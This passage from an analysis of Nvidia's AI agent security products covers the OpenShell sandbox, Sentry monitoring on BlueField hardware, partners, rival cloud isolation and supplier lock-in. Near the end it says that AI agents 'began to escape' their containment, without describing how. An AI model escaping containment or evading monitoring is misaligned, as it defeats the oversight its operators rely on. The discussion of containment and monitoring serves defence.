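Nvidia is also trying to shorten construction. In Berlin it introduced DSX POD, a reference design in which partners deliver seven NVL72 racks in containers, already wired, plumbed and tested. Nvidia says the design cuts deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia is moving from selling AI's most important component to selling "the operating model for AI".

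### What rivals can offer

If Nvidia is right about agents, other CPU makers should benefit too. AMD has already responded to Vera with its own rack comparison, and it also sells DPUs under the Pensando name. Intel gains whenever a company decides that its x86 servers are good enough for OpenShell. Nvidia is also partly Intel's ally, having agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel and buy custom x86 CPUs from it.

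Nvidia's Vera CPU uses Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that a processor can execute. So do the server CPUs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, called Graviton, Axion and Cobalt. The success of any of these chips gives developers more reason to support Arm. A company that adapts its agents to Vera can also move them more easily to one of the cloud providers' chips, which limits how dependent it becomes on Nvidia.

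The large cloud providers are Nvidia's most serious competitors here, as well as some of its biggest customers. They can buy its GPUs for models and run harnesses on their own CPUs. They also already have much of the security technology. Amazon moves networking, storage and security work onto its own Nitro cards, which do a similar job to BlueField. Its Bedrock AgentCore service runs each agent session in a separate microVM. Google developed gVisor, which places a protective layer between a container and the host's kernel, and now offers its own formal checks on policies. Microsoft makes the Execution Containers that OpenShell uses on Windows.

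A customer who rents everything from one of these clouds may therefore get good isolation without any Nvidia security product. Sentry's combination of traffic inspection and memory monitoring is harder to match, because a rival service would need to do both from hardware the agent can't control.

### Who has signed up

Nvidia's list of partners is long, but the companies on it have made very different commitments.

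| Stage | Companies | What the announcements describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running OpenShell | Nvidia | It uses OpenShell in its NemoClaw assistants |
| Adopters, according to Nvidia | CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow, Skild AI | They have "adopted" OpenShell, but some of their products are still waiting for it |
| Integrating it | SAP, ServiceNow, Red Hat and security companies including 1Password, Check Point and CrowdStrike | They are connecting OpenShell or the wider architecture to their own products |
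| Compatible | Canonical, SUSE, Microsoft Windows and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | OpenShell can run on their systems, although native Windows support is unfinished |
| Supplying agents | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity, Reflection, SpaceX Super Intelligence | Customers can run these companies' agents inside OpenShell |
| Exploring it | BBVA, Santander | The banks are considering it as a framework for agent safety and oversight |

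The adopters named in Nvidia's announcement of 1 December range from EY, an accounting firm, to Rockwell Automation, which makes factory equipment, and Skild AI, which develops software for robots. "Adopted" may include planned use, though. Delgado (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, a post published the same day, that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent. Both companies may already use OpenShell elsewhere.

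The text that Gibson reprints lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as companies whose agents customers can run on OpenShell, while 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts them among the companies taking part. A programmer can put Claude Code in a sandbox without Anthropic using OpenShell itself, so the list doesn't show that these companies use it. Nvidia doesn't name the model builders that are working with it on OpenShell for advanced research.

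The integrations with business software may matter more to ordinary companies. Many large businesses use SAP's software for accounts, orders and payroll, and an agent working in it needs limits on what it does there as well as on its files and network connections. ServiceNow's AI Passport is an early example of a link between business software and OpenShell.

Red Hat has gone further than most operating-system companies. In May it said it was a key contributor to OpenShell's open-source code and that work to integrate OpenShell with its AI platform was under way. It was also offering an early version of containers that use confidential computing. Nvidia has since published a version of its secure workspace for Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, so customers can examine a result of the partnership.

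The banks are at the earliest stage. Pogorelec describes them as "exploring", which could mean anything from reading the documentation to running a trial. A bank is a good test of the design because it has sensitive data, strict regulators and many old systems. If either bank put agents with access to customer accounts under Sentry's control, that would be much stronger evidence of demand than another company joining the list.

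These descriptions don't show how many agents each company runs in OpenShell or whether it also uses Sentry. A company can adopt OpenShell alone by installing free software on a server it already has, so the list of adopters is poor evidence that customers want the hardware.

### Dependence on one supplier

A company that follows the whole design would depend on Nvidia for its hardware, agent runtime and monitoring, and might also use Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform from which many companies download open models. Such a customer would have little bargaining power if Nvidia raised a price or ended support for an old product.

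Huang replied in March by calling Nvidia "the first vertically integrated but horizontally open company", according to the AI Accelerator Institute. "Vertically integrated" means that Nvidia makes every layer, and "horizontally open" means that others can build on those layers or use parts of them. The description fits some layers better than others.

OpenShell is fairly portable. It runs on x86 servers and the main clouds, its policies are text files, and anyone can copy and change its code. The donation to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation should help, but Nvidia could still have great influence if its engineers keep writing most of the code. Contributions from companies such as Red Hat therefore matter as much as the formal transfer.

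Sentry is much harder to replace. Its gateway uses rules for Open Policy Agent, which is open source, but many useful rules depend on what Argus finds in the host's memory. A company that gave up BlueField would have to get that evidence elsewhere or rewrite the rules to work without it.

Nvidia's verified skills could make a company dependent on Nvidia in a less obvious way, because the CUDA-X libraries they use need Nvidia GPUs. After a year, the company might have hundreds of automated tasks that rely on those libraries, even though its policies and harnesses could run anywhere. It can limit this dependence by keeping a version of each important task that uses ordinary tools and testing that version from time to time.

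Kerravala also points out that when nearly every AI workload runs on one company's code, a single flaw puts the whole industry at risk. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different monitoring system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw. About ten companies will be exposed in a typical year. If they all used the same system, none would be exposed in most years, but all 1,000 would be exposed at once in about one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but security firms would struggle to help all 1,000 companies at the same time.

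### Security as a sales argument

Nvidia has sold security technology for years, including BlueField and DOCA, mostly as a base for other companies' products. Kerravala had urged Nvidia to talk more about its role in AI security, and he welcomed the September platform for putting security at the center of the company's strategy. A skeptic could say that Nvidia found a new use for an old product line once agents began to escape.

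The escapes happened, and the labs involved had strong reasons to prevent them. Abdollahi and colleagues, who don't work for Nvidia, also want strong separation between an agent and its controls, but their Airlock system provides it without an extra card. There is therefore good evidence that agents need containment, but it is less certain that this requires a BlueField-4.

Nvidia gives OpenShell away, which also counts in its favor. If the company wanted only to sell hardware, it could have made the sandboxes work only on Vera. The free release could still help Nvidia sell Sentry, because every company that learns to write OpenShell policies is a potential customer.

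A company can test part of Nvidia's argument by installing OpenShell on servers it already owns and running its agents in microVMs for a few months. This would show whether the agents' tools take long enough to justify faster CPUs. The case for Sentry depends more on what the agents can reach, because a few months without an escape would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare but very expensive one.
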